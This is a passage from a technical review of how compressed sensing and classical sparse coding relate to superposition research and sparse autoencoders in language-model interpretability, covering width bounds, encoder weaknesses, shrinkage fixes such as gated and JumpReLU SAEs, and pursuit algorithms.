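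The absolute-value model was a small demonstration of computation. *Compressed Computation* (2025) objects that the early toy models mostly concerned representation and that their computation was largely trivial. Taking absolute values changes each feature separately, whereas most useful computation combines features.

### The theorem and what it covers

An appendix to *Toy Models of Superposition* connects the model formally to compressed sensing. Its theorem states that if the network recovers every sparse f to within a small error, and D has the restricted isometry property (it roughly preserves the lengths of sparse vectors), then m = Ω(k log(n/k)). This is the familiar bound for recovering k nonzero entries out of n.

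The proof turns the toy network into a compressed sensing algorithm. The algorithm keeps the k largest entries of the network's output and sets the others to zero. The remaining entries identify the active features, and solving a simple optimisation problem then gives their exact values. Because this is a sparse recovery method, it is subject to a lower bound that Do Ba, Indyk and others proved for all such methods in 2010.

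The theorem does not apply to many of the trained networks, because they violate its assumption. If two features point in opposite directions and both have the value 1, their contributions cancel and x is zero. D then maps a vector of length √2 to zero, which the restricted isometry property forbids. Three equally active features in a triangle also cancel. The networks tended to arrange features in opposite pairs over a wide range of sparsity, so the theorem does not cover some of the paper's main results.

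The bound also follows mostly from this assumption. If D has the restricted isometry property with a small enough constant, L1 minimisation can recover f from x, and the limit from 2010 applies whether or not the network's own readout works well. The bound is therefore a result about D, taken directly from compressed sensing.

Its most interesting consequence concerns how many features a layer can hold. For a fixed k, the expression k log(n/k) lets n grow exponentially with m. But in the toy model each feature is active with a fixed probability p = 1 − S, so k grows in proportion to n, and the condition becomes

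m = Ω(n · p · log(1/p))

For a given p, the number of features can then grow only linearly with the width, at a rate that depends on sparsity. If the unknown constant were 1, a layer of 512 neurons could hold about 11,000 features that are each active 1% of the time, or about 74,000 that are each active 0.1% of the time. Elhage and colleagues considered the linear growth good news for eliminating superposition, and the strong dependence on sparsity bad news. The result assumes that p stays fixed as n grows. If a wider layer adds rarer features, the average number active at once may hardly change, and the number of features could grow much faster than the width.

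### What was taken and what was added

Elhage and colleagues listed the differences between their network and compressed sensing. The most important is that the network is a much weaker decoder. A compressed sensing algorithm can run an optimisation for as long as it needs on each input, while the network has only one linear step and one ReLU. So if the best possible algorithm needs a certain width, the network needs at least that width, but a ReLU layer may fail where L1 minimisation is guaranteed to succeed.

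The measures of sparsity also differ, since compressed sensing counts nonzero entries and the toy model fixes the probability that each entry is nonzero. The two measures nearly agree when there are many independent features. Both subjects have sharp transitions, but in compressed sensing the transition is between recovering the whole vector and failing to, while in the toy model it is in how the network treats a single feature. Elhage and colleagues called the parallel "suspicious" and left open whether the connection is real.

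The older work thus supplied the condition that features be sparse, the bounds on recovery, and the expectation that the directions in D would be nearly perpendicular, which helped to justify reading features back with Dᵀ. Compressed sensing also suggested a way to deal with superposition. Anyone who knew all the feature directions could use it to recover the activations of the larger, imagined network from a layer's activations. Finding those directions was, in the paper's words, "a relatively standard *sparse coding* problem".

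"Toy Models of Superposition" added feature importance to the compressed sensing problem. A compressed sensing engineer usually wants to recover the whole signal, whereas a network can give up some features to represent others better. The paper also studied a dictionary D that is learned in training rather than designed, and gradient descent can leave D in an arrangement that isn't the best one. In some runs, features jumped from one fractional dimensionality to another during training, and the loss dropped suddenly as they did.

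Földiák's "ghost" items, absent objects that seem to be present when two real ones share a code, are a problem caused by features occurring together. Elhage and colleagues also presented the probability that features occur together as a notable difference from the neuroscience they had encountered, but it was less new than they thought. Their toy model added a way for the network to balance the harm from such confusions against the benefit of storing more features.

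The idea of computing on overlapping features is more plausibly new. Hillar and Sommer had considered compression as a way to send sparse activity from one brain area to another. The absolute value experiment suggests that a network can compute with a compressed code without decompressing it first.

Later researchers have relied on compressed sensing more directly. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) define superposition as x = Df with more features than neurons. They use compressed sensing to argue that the features can still be recovered if they are sparse enough and D is suitable. Two networks can therefore hold the same information and still look unrelated. If each compresses the same n features into m neurons with its own random D, standard measures of their similarity are about m/n, or 10% when there are ten features per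 neuron. In simulations where a trained decoder could recover the features, comparing those features removed most of the apparent difference.

### How much width a readout needs

Theorists have since replaced the question of how many features fit into a layer with the more exact question of how many a given kind of readout can recover. Shi and colleagues show why this matters with two features in one dimension. As in the earlier example, x = f₁ − f₂, but each feature is now 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise.

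A ReLU readout is wrong only when both features are active, which happens with probability p². It explains a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is about 99% when p is 1% and approaches 100% as p falls. A linear readout explains at most half, however sparse the features are, because half the variance of x comes from the other feature and rescaling x cannot separate the two. Overlap also gives a smaller error than storing only one feature whenever p is below ½. Storing one feature and always guessing zero for the other gives an expected squared error of p, while the overlapping code has a total error of 2p².

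Interpretability researchers often test whether a layer represents something by training a linear classifier, called a probe, on its activations. In this example, a linear probe would get a mediocre score for a feature that the next layer could read almost perfectly.

Linear readouts can still work in wider layers, but each reading picks up interference from the other active features. When features far outnumber dimensions, some overlaps must be at least about 1/√m, so the interference from k active features can reach roughly k/√m. Keeping this interference below a fixed level by limiting the overlaps takes a width m proportional to k². The coherence guarantee for matching pursuit and basis pursuit also requires a width proportional to k², but only because its proof is conservative. For linear readouts, Shi and colleagues report a 2026 proof by Garg and others that the width must grow almost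 as fast as k², even if one designs both D and the readout. Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly quadruples the width that linear readouts need, but only about doubles the width needed for L1 minimisation with a suitable D.

This result covers the worst case, in which the readout must be accurate for every combination of k features. The proof of the lower limit also assumes that k is no larger than about log n. A network that only has to do well on typical inputs may need less width. For a fixed k, even a linear readout can handle a number of features that grows exponentially with the width, so the obstacle is having many features active at once.

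As Shi and colleagues describe, Scherlis and others made the role of sparsity more precise with a quadratic model, in which sharing a dimension is beneficial for some features only if the kurtosis of the feature values is above 3. Kurtosis measures how much of a variable's variation comes from rare, large values, and a bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. Sparse features usually have much higher kurtosis, as do the priors in Olshausen and Field's model.

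### How much loss superposition can save

A network may be able to recover overlapping features without gaining much from it. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, calculated the possible gain for a simplified toy model that gives all features equal importance, leaves out b, and replaces ReLU with an odd power such as t³.

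If the feature directions are perpendicular, the best network reduces the loss by an amount proportional to p · m, which corresponds to storing m features. With overlapping directions and a cubic readout, the reduction can be proportional to p · m³, so the layer performs as though it had m³ dimensions, up to a constant factor. This requires more than m³ features, each active with a probability below about 1/m³. Cubing helps because it shrinks an overlap of 0.1 to 0.001 but leaves a perfect match of 1 unchanged.

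Proving that the gain is achievable requires m³ directions in m dimensions with all their overlaps below a constant divided by √m. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner built them from finite fields, borrowing a type of construction that, they noted, researchers had used extensively to design measurement matrices for compressed sensing. But they doubt that gradient descent would ever find such highly structured directions. The size of the gain for less sparse features also remains an open question.

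### The price of computing

A network may need to be larger to compute with features than to represent them. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024), Adler and Shavit proved what they describe as the first lower bounds on the network size needed for this computation. They considered networks that take on-or-off features as inputs and output the logical AND of many pairs of them. If only a few outputs are active at once, representing N outputs takes a width of only about log N.

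Computing them takes far more neurons because the weights must specify which ANDs to output and in what order. This requirement does not depend on interference. Suppose one architecture must be able to output any N chosen ANDs in any order, depending on its weights. There are N! orders, and each needs different weights, so the weights must hold at least log₂(N!) bits, which is roughly N log N. A network with m neurons per layer and a fixed number of layers has about m² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, m must be at least proportional to √(N log N). For a million outputs, log₂(N!) is about 18.5 million bits, so a single square layer with 16-bit weights would need at least 1,075 neurons. Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that come close to their limit when at most two inputs are active.

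The argument applies to architectures that must be able to compute any member of a large family of functions. A particular function may need a much smaller network. Shi and colleagues report that Kaarel Hänni and others designed a layer that makes every pairwise AND of n features readable by a linear map. Each neuron is connected to a random subset of the inputs and is active when at least two of them are on. The necessary width grows only as the eighth power of log n, but for a million features (log₂ n)⁸ is about 25 billion, so the result has little bearing on networks of realistic size.

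The evidence is mixed on whether training finds such solutions. Dan Braun and others trained 50 neurons to apply ReLU to each of 100 features, and got a lower loss than a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest. They took this as a sign of computation in superposition. Shi and colleagues describe two follow-up studies from 2026. Bhagat and others showed that the task had accidentally included some linear mixing of the features, and that the advantage disappeared without it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained on the unmixed task. With the usual squared error, the network handled half the features and ignored the others. With the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes much more heavily, the network spread each feature over five to seven neurons and used each neuron for ten to twelve features. They tested this code by moving one feature's pattern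 of activity to another feature's neurons, and the network's output switched to the other feature in every pair they tried.

Hänni and others also proved that suitable random layers, with no training, make the AND of every pair of features readable by a linear map. A probe that finds the AND of two features in a layer of a real network may therefore have found something the network never learned to compute and does not use.

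## The sparse autoencoder and the algorithms it replaced

When interpretability researchers began trying in late 2022 to find feature directions from activation vectors alone, they mostly chose the sparse autoencoder (SAE) over the more complex classical dictionary learning algorithms.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, the encoder computes the latents f from an activation vector x:

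f = ReLU(W(x − a) + b)

The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector from the latents:

x̂ = Df + a

The matrix W has one row per latent, with a weight for each neuron. The encoder subtracts a constant vector a from x, takes the dot product of the result with each row of W, and adds the corresponding entry of a constant vector b. The ReLU then sets any negative values to zero, so every latent is either zero or positive. The decoder multiplies each atom by its latent, sums the results and adds a.

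Training minimises the familiar sum of reconstruction error and L1 penalty, averaged over many activation vectors:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The training program runs a batch of vectors through both equations, works out how a small change to each number in W, D, a and b would affect the loss, and adjusts each number slightly to reduce it. Nobody has to label any features. The program also keeps every atom at length 1, for the same reason that Olshausen and Field controlled the length of theirs.

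A latent can also die, meaning it stops responding to any input. Its ReLU then always outputs zero, so small changes to the latent's weights don't affect the loss and training can't revive it. Bricken and colleagues periodically looked for dead latents and reset their encoder weights to match activation vectors that the SAE was reconstructing poorly.

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, simplified the encoder by using the dictionary in both directions:

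f = ReLU(Dᵀx + b)

This halves the memory that the SAE needs and reflects an expectation that the same direction both detects and represents a feature. That expectation may be wrong. Neel Nanda, who replicated Anthropic's main results in a comment published with the paper, let the encoder and decoder directions differ and found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between them. He suggested that the encoder's direction has to avoid interference from similar features, while the decoder's should point along the feature itself.

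The simplified encoder is the same as the readout in *Toy Models of Superposition*, but an SAE starts with the activation vector instead of the features and rebuilds the vector from the features it reads off.

### One pass instead of a search

Classical dictionary learning looks for the same D and f, and often minimises the same objective, but it obtains f differently. An algorithm such as ISTA starts with all the weights at zero and improves them over many iterations, separately for every input. If the weights can't be negative, the first iteration computes ReLU(Dᵀx + b) with a negative b, up to a scale factor, so the simplified SAE encoder is one iteration of ISTA. In later iterations, active atoms suppress the atoms that overlap with them, whereas an SAE's latents don't influence one another.

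The three-atom example from compressed sensing shows what the missing rounds would have done. The atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2, and the activation vector is (1, 1), which the diagonal atom can rebuild alone with a weight of 1.41. Matching the vector against each atom gives

Dᵀx = (1, 1, 1.41)

With b = 0, all three latents fire, and the decoder outputs (2, 2), twice the correct vector. With b = −1 for every latent, the activations are (0, 0, 0.41). Only the correct latent fires, but its activation is too low, so the decoder outputs about (0.29, 0.29).

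The value b = −1 also works only for a narrow range of inputs. If the activation vector doubles to (2, 2), the latents become (1, 1, 1.83) and all three fire again. If it halves to (0.5, 0.5), none fire. Minimising the L1 norm over exact solutions would select only the diagonal atom, with weights of 2.83 and 0.71 respectively. In Olshausen and Field's network, the diagonal unit would inhibit the other two in proportion to its own activity, so the inhibition would adjust to the strength of the input, whereas an SAE uses a fixed threshold for each latent.

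In return, an SAE takes much less computation than ISTA. With 512 neurons and 4,096 atoms, matching a vector against the whole dictionary takes about two million multiplications, and so does rebuilding the vector. An SAE does each step once, while ISTA does both in every round, so a hundred rounds take about a hundred times as many multiplications.

### Known features in synthetic data

In December 2022, three months after *Toy Models of Superposition*, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the AI safety company Conjecture published an interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They built artificial activation vectors from known features, as Olshausen and Field had done with artificial images, so that they could check whether the method recovered those features. The data had 512 random feature directions in 256 dimensions. Some features were active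 more often than others, and some tended to occur together. After training an SAE, they matched each true feature to the SAE's closest atom and averaged the cosine similarities of the pairs.

The atoms closely matched the true features, to the researchers' "slight surprise". They had thought that an SAE might reconstruct the vectors well from the wrong directions, and this happened when the L1 penalty was too weak. When the penalty was too strong, too few latents were active. Penalties between about 0.03 and 0.3 worked, and giving the SAE up to eight times as many latents as there were features did little harm to the result.

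Hillar and Sommer's identifiability theorem makes the finding less surprising, but it does not establish that gradient descent with a one-pass encoder will find the true dictionary, even approximately. The Conjecture researchers cited Olshausen and Field's 1996 paper and described the SAE as one of the simplest and most scalable sparse coding algorithms. They borrowed the problem and the method, and learned from their own experiment that it was good enough.

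Their results on a real language model were much less clear. They trained SAEs on a six-layer transformer. Nobody knew its true features, so they compared dictionaries of different sizes with one another. They reasoned that a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one, so dictionaries that agree are probably right. Arora and colleagues had used much the same check on word vectors. Agreement peaked at the correct dictionary size on the synthetic data, but on the language model, dictionaries of different sizes often contained quite different features.

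The Conjecture researchers estimated very tentatively that this small model, with 256-entry activation vectors between layers, represented more than 100,000 features. They warned that extracting features from the largest models might cost more than training them. In a later comment on the report, Sharkey regretted giving the figure because many people had read too much into it. Sharkey strongly suspected that the SAEs had needed more training, and said the team had mistakenly divided the L1 penalty by the number of latents, which weakened it as the dictionary grew and made good settings harder to find.

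The synthetic result held up better. *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* reproduced it and mentions that Trenton Bricken at Anthropic had also reproduced it.

### Language models

Cunningham and colleagues, whose project Sharkey supervised, applied the method to Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open language models. To score each latent automatically, they had a language model read passages that activated it and describe what the passages had in common. A model then used the description to predict the latent's activity on other passages, and the score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. The first five latents in one early layer scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The description "actions performed by a subject or object" was worse than no prediction, at −0.11, while "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55.

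On average, the latents in the early layers scored far higher than single neurons, random directions, or the directions found by principal and independent component analysis. The advantage shrank in deeper layers. By layer 4 of Pythia-70M, independent component analysis did about as well, and in the final layer the SAE was hardly better than the alternatives. Cunningham and colleagues suggested that the scoring method might be partly responsible, because late features are often best explained by their effect on the output, which the scoring model was not given.

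They also tested whether the latents affected the model's predictions. Given a sentence in which Alice and Bob go to a shop and Alice gives a snack to somebody, the model should predict "Bob". They ran the model on the same sentence with another name in Bob's place, recorded the latents, then edited the activation vectors for the original sentence towards the recorded values, a few latents at a time. This brought the predictions close to those for the altered sentence with fewer and smaller edits than editing principal components required. A dictionary trained without the L1 penalty had no such advantage, which suggests that sparsity was responsible.

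Anthropic had meanwhile tried to build models without superposition by training them so that few neurons were active at once, but this did not make the neurons interpretable. Bricken and colleagues explain why with a small example. Suppose a single neuron is either on or off, and four equally likely features each call for a different next token. If the neuron is on only for feature A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and otherwise splits its prediction evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ · ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always splits its prediction evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training a model to predict text therefore favors the polysemantic neuron, even without superposition.

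This left decomposing the activations after training. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from their 512-neuron layer, and evaluated the one with 4,096 latents in several ways:

- One of the authors, Adam Jermyn, scored latents and neurons without knowing which were which. He considered examples from the whole range of a unit's activity, because many polysemantic neurons look as if they have one meaning if one examines only the strongest examples. The median score was 12 for the latents and 0 for the neurons, where 0 meant that he could not even form a hypothesis. Scores above 8 indicated that a unit was quite interpretable.
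- Anthropic's model Claude wrote an explanation of each unit and used it to judge which tokens the unit makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.
- Replacing the neurons' activity with the SAE's reconstruction preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to predicting text. The SAE with 131,072 latents preserved 94.5%.

Jermyn's sample was small, at 412 ranges of activity from 162 units. The evaluation also left out 460 of the 4,096 latents, which were dead or active on fewer than one token in a million. But the difference between latents and neurons is too large for these choices to explain. The latents were also more reproducible than the neurons. When Bricken and colleagues trained a second language model from a different random start, the typical latent correlated at 0.72 with its counterpart there, compared with 0.46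 for neurons.

Who borrowed the SAE from whom is partly documented. Bricken and colleagues wrote that Sharkey and colleagues "deserve credit for focusing on dictionary learning and especially the sparse autoencoder approach", whereas Anthropic had been exploring it in parallel with several others. But Sharkey and colleagues thanked Trenton Bricken for comments in their Conjecture report, so the two groups were already in contact when it appeared. According to Anthropic's statement of contributions, Bricken also first implemented SAEs there and argued for them. Neither group claimed to have invented the method, and the credit given to Sharkey and colleagues for concentrating on it does not establish who thought of it first.

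### Why Anthropic gave up the classical algorithms

Bricken and colleagues had tried several classical dictionary learning methods and preferred the SAE for two reasons, the first of which was scale. They believed that finding the features of a model trained on a large and varied body of text takes a very large number of activation vectors. In 2021, Yun and colleagues needed about two days on one graphics card to learn a dictionary from 40 million vectors with an iterative solver. At that rate, 8 billion vectors would take about 400 days. Using many graphics cards at once would shorten this, but a company would also want to train many dictionaries with different settings.

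The other reason was a worry that iterative methods might be "too strong" and recover features from the activations that the network itself cannot access. Exact sparse recovery is NP-hard, so the network is not doing that. An SAE's encoder closely resembles a layer of the network, so it should be about as good as the network at separating overlapping features.

This worry is sensible because Hillar and Sommer had recovered edge-like filters from image data that had been compressed by a random matrix, which uses no features. A good enough solver can find structure from the world that survives in a network's activations even if the network doesn't use it.

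However, it has several weaknesses as an argument for the SAE. The NP-hardness of the exact problem doesn't distinguish the SAE from the classical algorithms, because they don't solve that problem either. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that these algorithms typically solve a relaxed problem or search greedily. Such a method could still be stronger than a network layer, but only by degree.

An SAE's encoder can also be more or less powerful than the part of the network that processes the activations. In Anthropic's one-layer model, only a nearly linear map lies between the 512 neurons and the output. An encoder with a ReLU can extract information from these neurons that no linear map could, so by this standard the SAE is too strong. In a deep model, the encoder is likely too weak, because many later layers can process an activation vector and together compute far more than a single ReLU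 layer. The SAE could then miss features that the model uses.

Even a weak decoding method can find information that the network does not use, as Hänni and others' result about linear probes on random layers shows.

The most direct way to find out whether a network uses a feature is to change the feature and observe the output. Bricken and colleagues also did this. When they removed the Arabic script feature from the activations, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters. When they held a feature at a high value, the model generated text that matched their interpretation of that feature. The SAE had learned from the activations alone, without information about their effect on the output, so these experiments were an independent test. One could apply the same test to a dictionary from K-SVD or any other classical algorithm and discard the atoms that had no effect, so there is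 less need to avoid strong solvers.

### The amortisation gap

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, argued that the encoder's weakness is a drawback rather than a safeguard. They proved that an SAE's encoder must have an amortisation gap, even when compressed sensing guarantees that the true weights are recoverable. This gap is the difference between the sparse weights the encoder produces in one pass and the best ones an unrestricted method could find.

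The three atoms above illustrate the difficulty. The latent for the diagonal atom should be silent for (1, 0) and (0, 1) at any strength, so neither its encoder weights nor its constant b can be positive. But then the latent must also be silent for (1, 1), where it should fire.

The general proof concerns data in which two or more features can be active at once. When only feature A is active, the latent for feature B must be zero, so A's contribution to it before the ReLU must be zero or negative. When B is also active, the encoder adds A's contribution to B's correct value before applying the ReLU, so the result is correct only if A's contribution is exactly zero. The same holds for every pair of features, so the encoder would need a separate reading for each of the n features, free of interference from the others. An activation vector with m entries allows at most m such readings, and in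 superposition n is greater than m.

The proof rules out perfect recovery but does not determine the size of the error, which could be small in a wide layer with few active features. O'Neill and colleagues therefore measured the error on synthetic data, mostly with 16 features in 8 dimensions and three active at a time. They scored each method by how closely the recovered weights correlated with the true ones. When both the dictionary and the weights were unknown, classical sparse coding scored more than 10% higher than the SAE. It scored higher for nearly every combination of sizes they tried, and the gap was largest where compressed sensing theory predicts that recovery is possible.

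They also compared three encoders on GPT-2 Small, an older language model from OpenAI. Each learned 16,896 atoms for activation vectors with 768 entries. One was an ordinary SAE, and another had an extra hidden layer in its encoder. The third used a sparse coding algorithm in the tradition of Olshausen and Field, with 100 optimisation steps per batch. To measure interpretability, one copy of GPT-4o explained each latent and another used the explanation to predict which passages would activate it. The F1 score summarises the accuracy of these predictions.

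| Encoder | Reconstruction error (normalised) | Average number of active latents | Dead latents | Median F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 0.061 | 36 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| SAE with an extra hidden layer | 0.055 | 31 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Sparse coding | 0.070 | 19, ignoring tiny values | none | about 0.6 |

The more powerful encoder, which had a hidden layer, gave much more interpretable latents. O'Neill and colleagues took this to refute the assumption that interpretability requires a simple encoder. Sparse coding did no better than the ordinary SAE, but they had not optimised their implementation for data on this scale, so the comparison is not a fair test of the classical approach.

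These scores measure how interpretable the latents are, but the worry about strong solvers is that they may recover facts about the text that GPT-2 does not use. Latents that encode such facts could still be very interpretable. Answering the objection would require showing that changing the stronger encoder's latents affects the model's output at least as much as changing the weaker encoder's.

There is also direct evidence that interpretability scores can mislead in this way. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports that standard measures of SAE quality are broadly similar for trained transformers and for ones with random weights, which have learned nothing. Bricken and colleagues had run a similar check by shuffling their model's weights. They found many latents for single tokens but could make little sense of the rest, and concluded that training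 creates richer structure. Their result may differ because they inspected the latents themselves instead of relying on summary scores.

More recent experiments suggest that the main problem is the learned dictionary rather than the encoder. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used synthetic data to test how well different methods handle new combinations of familiar features. For example, the training data might pair feature 1 with feature 2 and feature 2 with feature 3, while the test data pair 1 with 3. Given the true dictionary, an iterative solver (FISTA) handled the new combinations almost perfectly, even with 10,000 features. Replacing an SAE's encoder with the same solver, while keeping the SAE's learned dictionary, barely helped because many of the dictionary's atoms pointed in the wrong directions.

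Learning the dictionary with FISTA worked better on small problems. With 100 features in 47 dimensions, the correlation between recovered and true weights rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 as the training set grew to 1,000 examples. More data did not close the gap for SAEs. But with 5,000 features, classical dictionary learning also failed. Its atoms had an average cosine similarity of about 0.25 with the true ones, and it recovered the weights about as poorly as the SAEs did.

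These results are compatible with O'Neill and colleagues' theorem. An SAE learns its dictionary from the codes its own encoder produces, so much of the damage from a weak encoder may happen during training, and a better solver can't undo it afterwards. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the classical method has no such encoder and still fails on large problems.

### From 512 neurons to large models

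Use of SAEs grew quickly after 2023. By the end of 2024, OpenAI had trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, Anthropic had applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, and a group led by Tom Lieberum had released SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 2 models. Other researchers had changed the penalty and the encoder. Results since have been mixed. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and others found that classifiers using SAE latents did no better than classifiers using the raw activations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues reproduced this on Pythia-70M, where both were right 92.21% of the time. *The Price of Amortized inference in Sparse Autoencoders* argues that using one encoder for every input inherently conflicts with finding the best code for each, and examines how this relates to faults such as dead latents. Researchers now also describe the method's origins more openly. *The Independence Prior of SAEs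 Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), for example, defines an SAE as an amortised approximation to sparse coding. The classical algorithms have also become practical on larger models. Barin-Pacela and colleagues used FISTA to learn 16,384 atoms from Gemma-2-2B and tested the resulting codes on eight text classification tasks. The codes gave an average accuracy of 95.8%, compared with 94.6% for an SAE and 95.6% for the raw activations.

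## Older solutions that interpretability researchers met again

As SAEs spread, their users found problems and developed fixes. Statisticians and signal-processing engineers had addressed several of the same problems decades earlier. Some interpretability researchers adopted the older fixes and credited them, while others developed similar ones themselves.

### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty sets most weights to zero, which is its purpose, but it also makes the remaining weights too small. In the three-atom example, the diagonal atom rebuilds the vector (1, 1) exactly with a weight of √2. If we minimise ‖x − Df‖² + λ‖f‖₁ instead and give the diagonal atom a weight a, the cost is (√2 − a)² + λa, which is lowest at

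a = √2 − λ/2

(Some texts put a factor of ½ in front of the squared error, which gives √2 − λ.) With λ = 0.2, the weight falls from 1.41 to 1.31. The penalty subtracts 0.1 whatever the feature's strength, so it barely changes a feature with a strength of 10 but eliminates one with a strength below 0.1.

Statisticians know this effect from the lasso (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator), a form of linear regression with an L1 penalty. One remedy is to use the lasso only to select variables, then refit their weights without the penalty. Orthogonal matching pursuit avoids the problem because it has no penalty and refits the selected weights at every step.

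Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, derived the same formula for a single feature that is either on or off. They trained SAEs with 2,048 latents on every layer of Pythia-70M. In all layers but the last, the reconstructions were on average only 84% to 89% as long as the original activation vectors. To correct this, they froze the encoder to keep the same latents active, then retrained the decoder without the penalty, adding a scaling factor for each latent. This reduced the reconstruction error by 9% and undid 24% of the harm to the model's predictions caused by replacing the activations with their reconstructions. When they retrained the encoder too, far more latents became active.

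In an appendix to their post, they cite the lasso and write that refitting after it "mirrors our approach". The wording suggests that they noticed the similarity rather than followed the earlier method, so they seem to have reinvented it and promptly acknowledged the precedent.

Wright and Sharkey's repair is also weaker than the statistical one, which computes new weights for every data set. Their repair multiplies a latent by the same factor on every input where it is active, and no single factor can undo a fixed subtraction from activations of different strengths. If the penalty turns strengths of 1 and 3 into 0.9 and 2.9, a factor of 1.11 restores the weaker activation but turns the stronger one into 3.22. The lasso formula also doesn't explain everything that Wright and Sharkey measured. Weak latents needed larger corrections, as the formula predicts, but so did latents that were active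 often, and the formula doesn't include frequency.

### Choosing the latents and setting their strength

*Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) removed shrinkage during training instead of afterwards. One part of the encoder determines which latents are active, and another determines how strongly. The L1 penalty applies only to the first part. The two parts share their directions, so the encoder needs only two extra numbers per latent. Gated SAEs produced reconstructions of the right length and often needed only half as many active latents as ordinary SAEs for comparable accuracy. In a blinded study, human raters found their latents about as interpretable as those of ordinary SAEs.

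In a control experiment, Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze the directions of an ordinary SAE and learned only a scale and a shift for each latent. This eliminated the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap to the gated SAE, so the L1 penalty had apparently also made the learned directions worse. The lasso doesn't have this problem, because its atoms are measured variables that stay fixed. Refitting after selection, the statisticians' remedy for shrinkage, would therefore have helped SAEs less than one might expect.

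The gated SAE was partly inspired by classical dictionary learning. The paper's acknowledgements thank Romeo Valentin for conversations about K-SVD that "inspired part of our work", without specifying which part, and the paper notes that K-SVD also works in two stages. The gating itself came from gated linear units, a component of neural networks.

With shared directions, a gated encoder is equivalent to a single layer with an unusual activation function:

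JumpReLU(z) = z if z is greater than a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise

In *Jumping Ahead* (2024), Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues built a simpler SAE around this function. Signal-processing engineers call the rule hard thresholding. The alternative, soft thresholding, subtracts a constant from every value that survives, as a ReLU with a negative b does. For the activation vector (1, 1), a ReLU with b = −1 reduced the correct latent from 1.41 to 0.41. A JumpReLU with θ = 1.2 leaves it at 1.41, and the decoder outputs (1, 1) exactly. But the threshold is still fixed, so if the activation vector doubles, all three matches exceed 1.2 and all three latents fire.

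*Jumping Ahead* also replaces the L1 penalty with a penalty on the number of active latents, for which L1 was a substitute. For an isolated feature, keeping a weight z reduces the squared error by z² and adds λ to the penalty, so it lowers the total loss when z exceeds √λ. The penalty does not shrink weights that are kept. During training, a tiny change to the threshold θ almost never switches a latent on or off for a single input, so the loss on one input usually can't be used to tell which way to move θ. The average loss over many inputs does change smoothly, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimated its slope from inputs whose matches fall very close to the threshold. This does not overcome the NP-hardness of exact sparse recovery, because training sets one threshold per latent and never searches for the best set of atoms for an input.

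On Gemma 2 9B, with 131,072 latents, JumpReLU SAEs were more accurate than gated SAEs at the same sparsity, and as accurate as top-k SAEs or slightly better. Rajamanoharan and colleagues called this a "mild improvement". They traced the activation function to neural-network papers from 2015 and 2019. They cited matching pursuit and sparse coding as forerunners of dictionary learning, but did not mention thresholding in signal processing. This suggests that they took the function from deep learning, although signal-processing engineers used the same mathematics.

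Top-k SAEs, which OpenAI took from Makhzani and Frey's k-sparse autoencoder, use no sparsity penalty. The encoder keeps the k largest matches without shrinking them. With k = 1, it picks only the diagonal atom for (1, 1), (2, 2) and any other multiple, which no fixed threshold can do. But it assigns k latents to every input, however simple or complicated.

### Pursuit algorithms return

A top-k encoder still matches all the atoms against the input at once, so it can count the same part of the input more than once when atoms overlap. With atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal (1, 1)/√2, the matches for the activation vector (3, 1) are 3, 1 and 2.83. Keeping the best two gives the first atom a weight of 3 and the diagonal atom 2.83, so the decoder outputs (5, 2). Matching pursuit also gives the first atom a weight of 3, but it then subtracts that atom's contribution, leaving (0, 1). The second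 atom matches this remainder best, and giving it a weight of 1 reconstructs the input exactly.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues revived pursuit to measure the quality of an SAE's dictionary separately from that of its encoder. In an experiment contributed by Lewis Smith, they discarded the encoders of trained SAEs and ran gradient pursuit on the remaining dictionaries. Gradient pursuit, which Blumensath and Davies published in 2008, approximates orthogonal matching pursuit using only matrix multiplications, which suits the chips that train neural networks. With this inference-time optimisation, they found that Gated SAEs had slightly better dictionaries. More surprisingly, dictionaries trained with about 100 active latents per input did better than those trained with about 10, even when pursuit could use only 10 atoms. Training at the target sparsity is therefore not the best way to get a dictionary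 for that sparsity, at least when a pursuit algorithm does the decoding.

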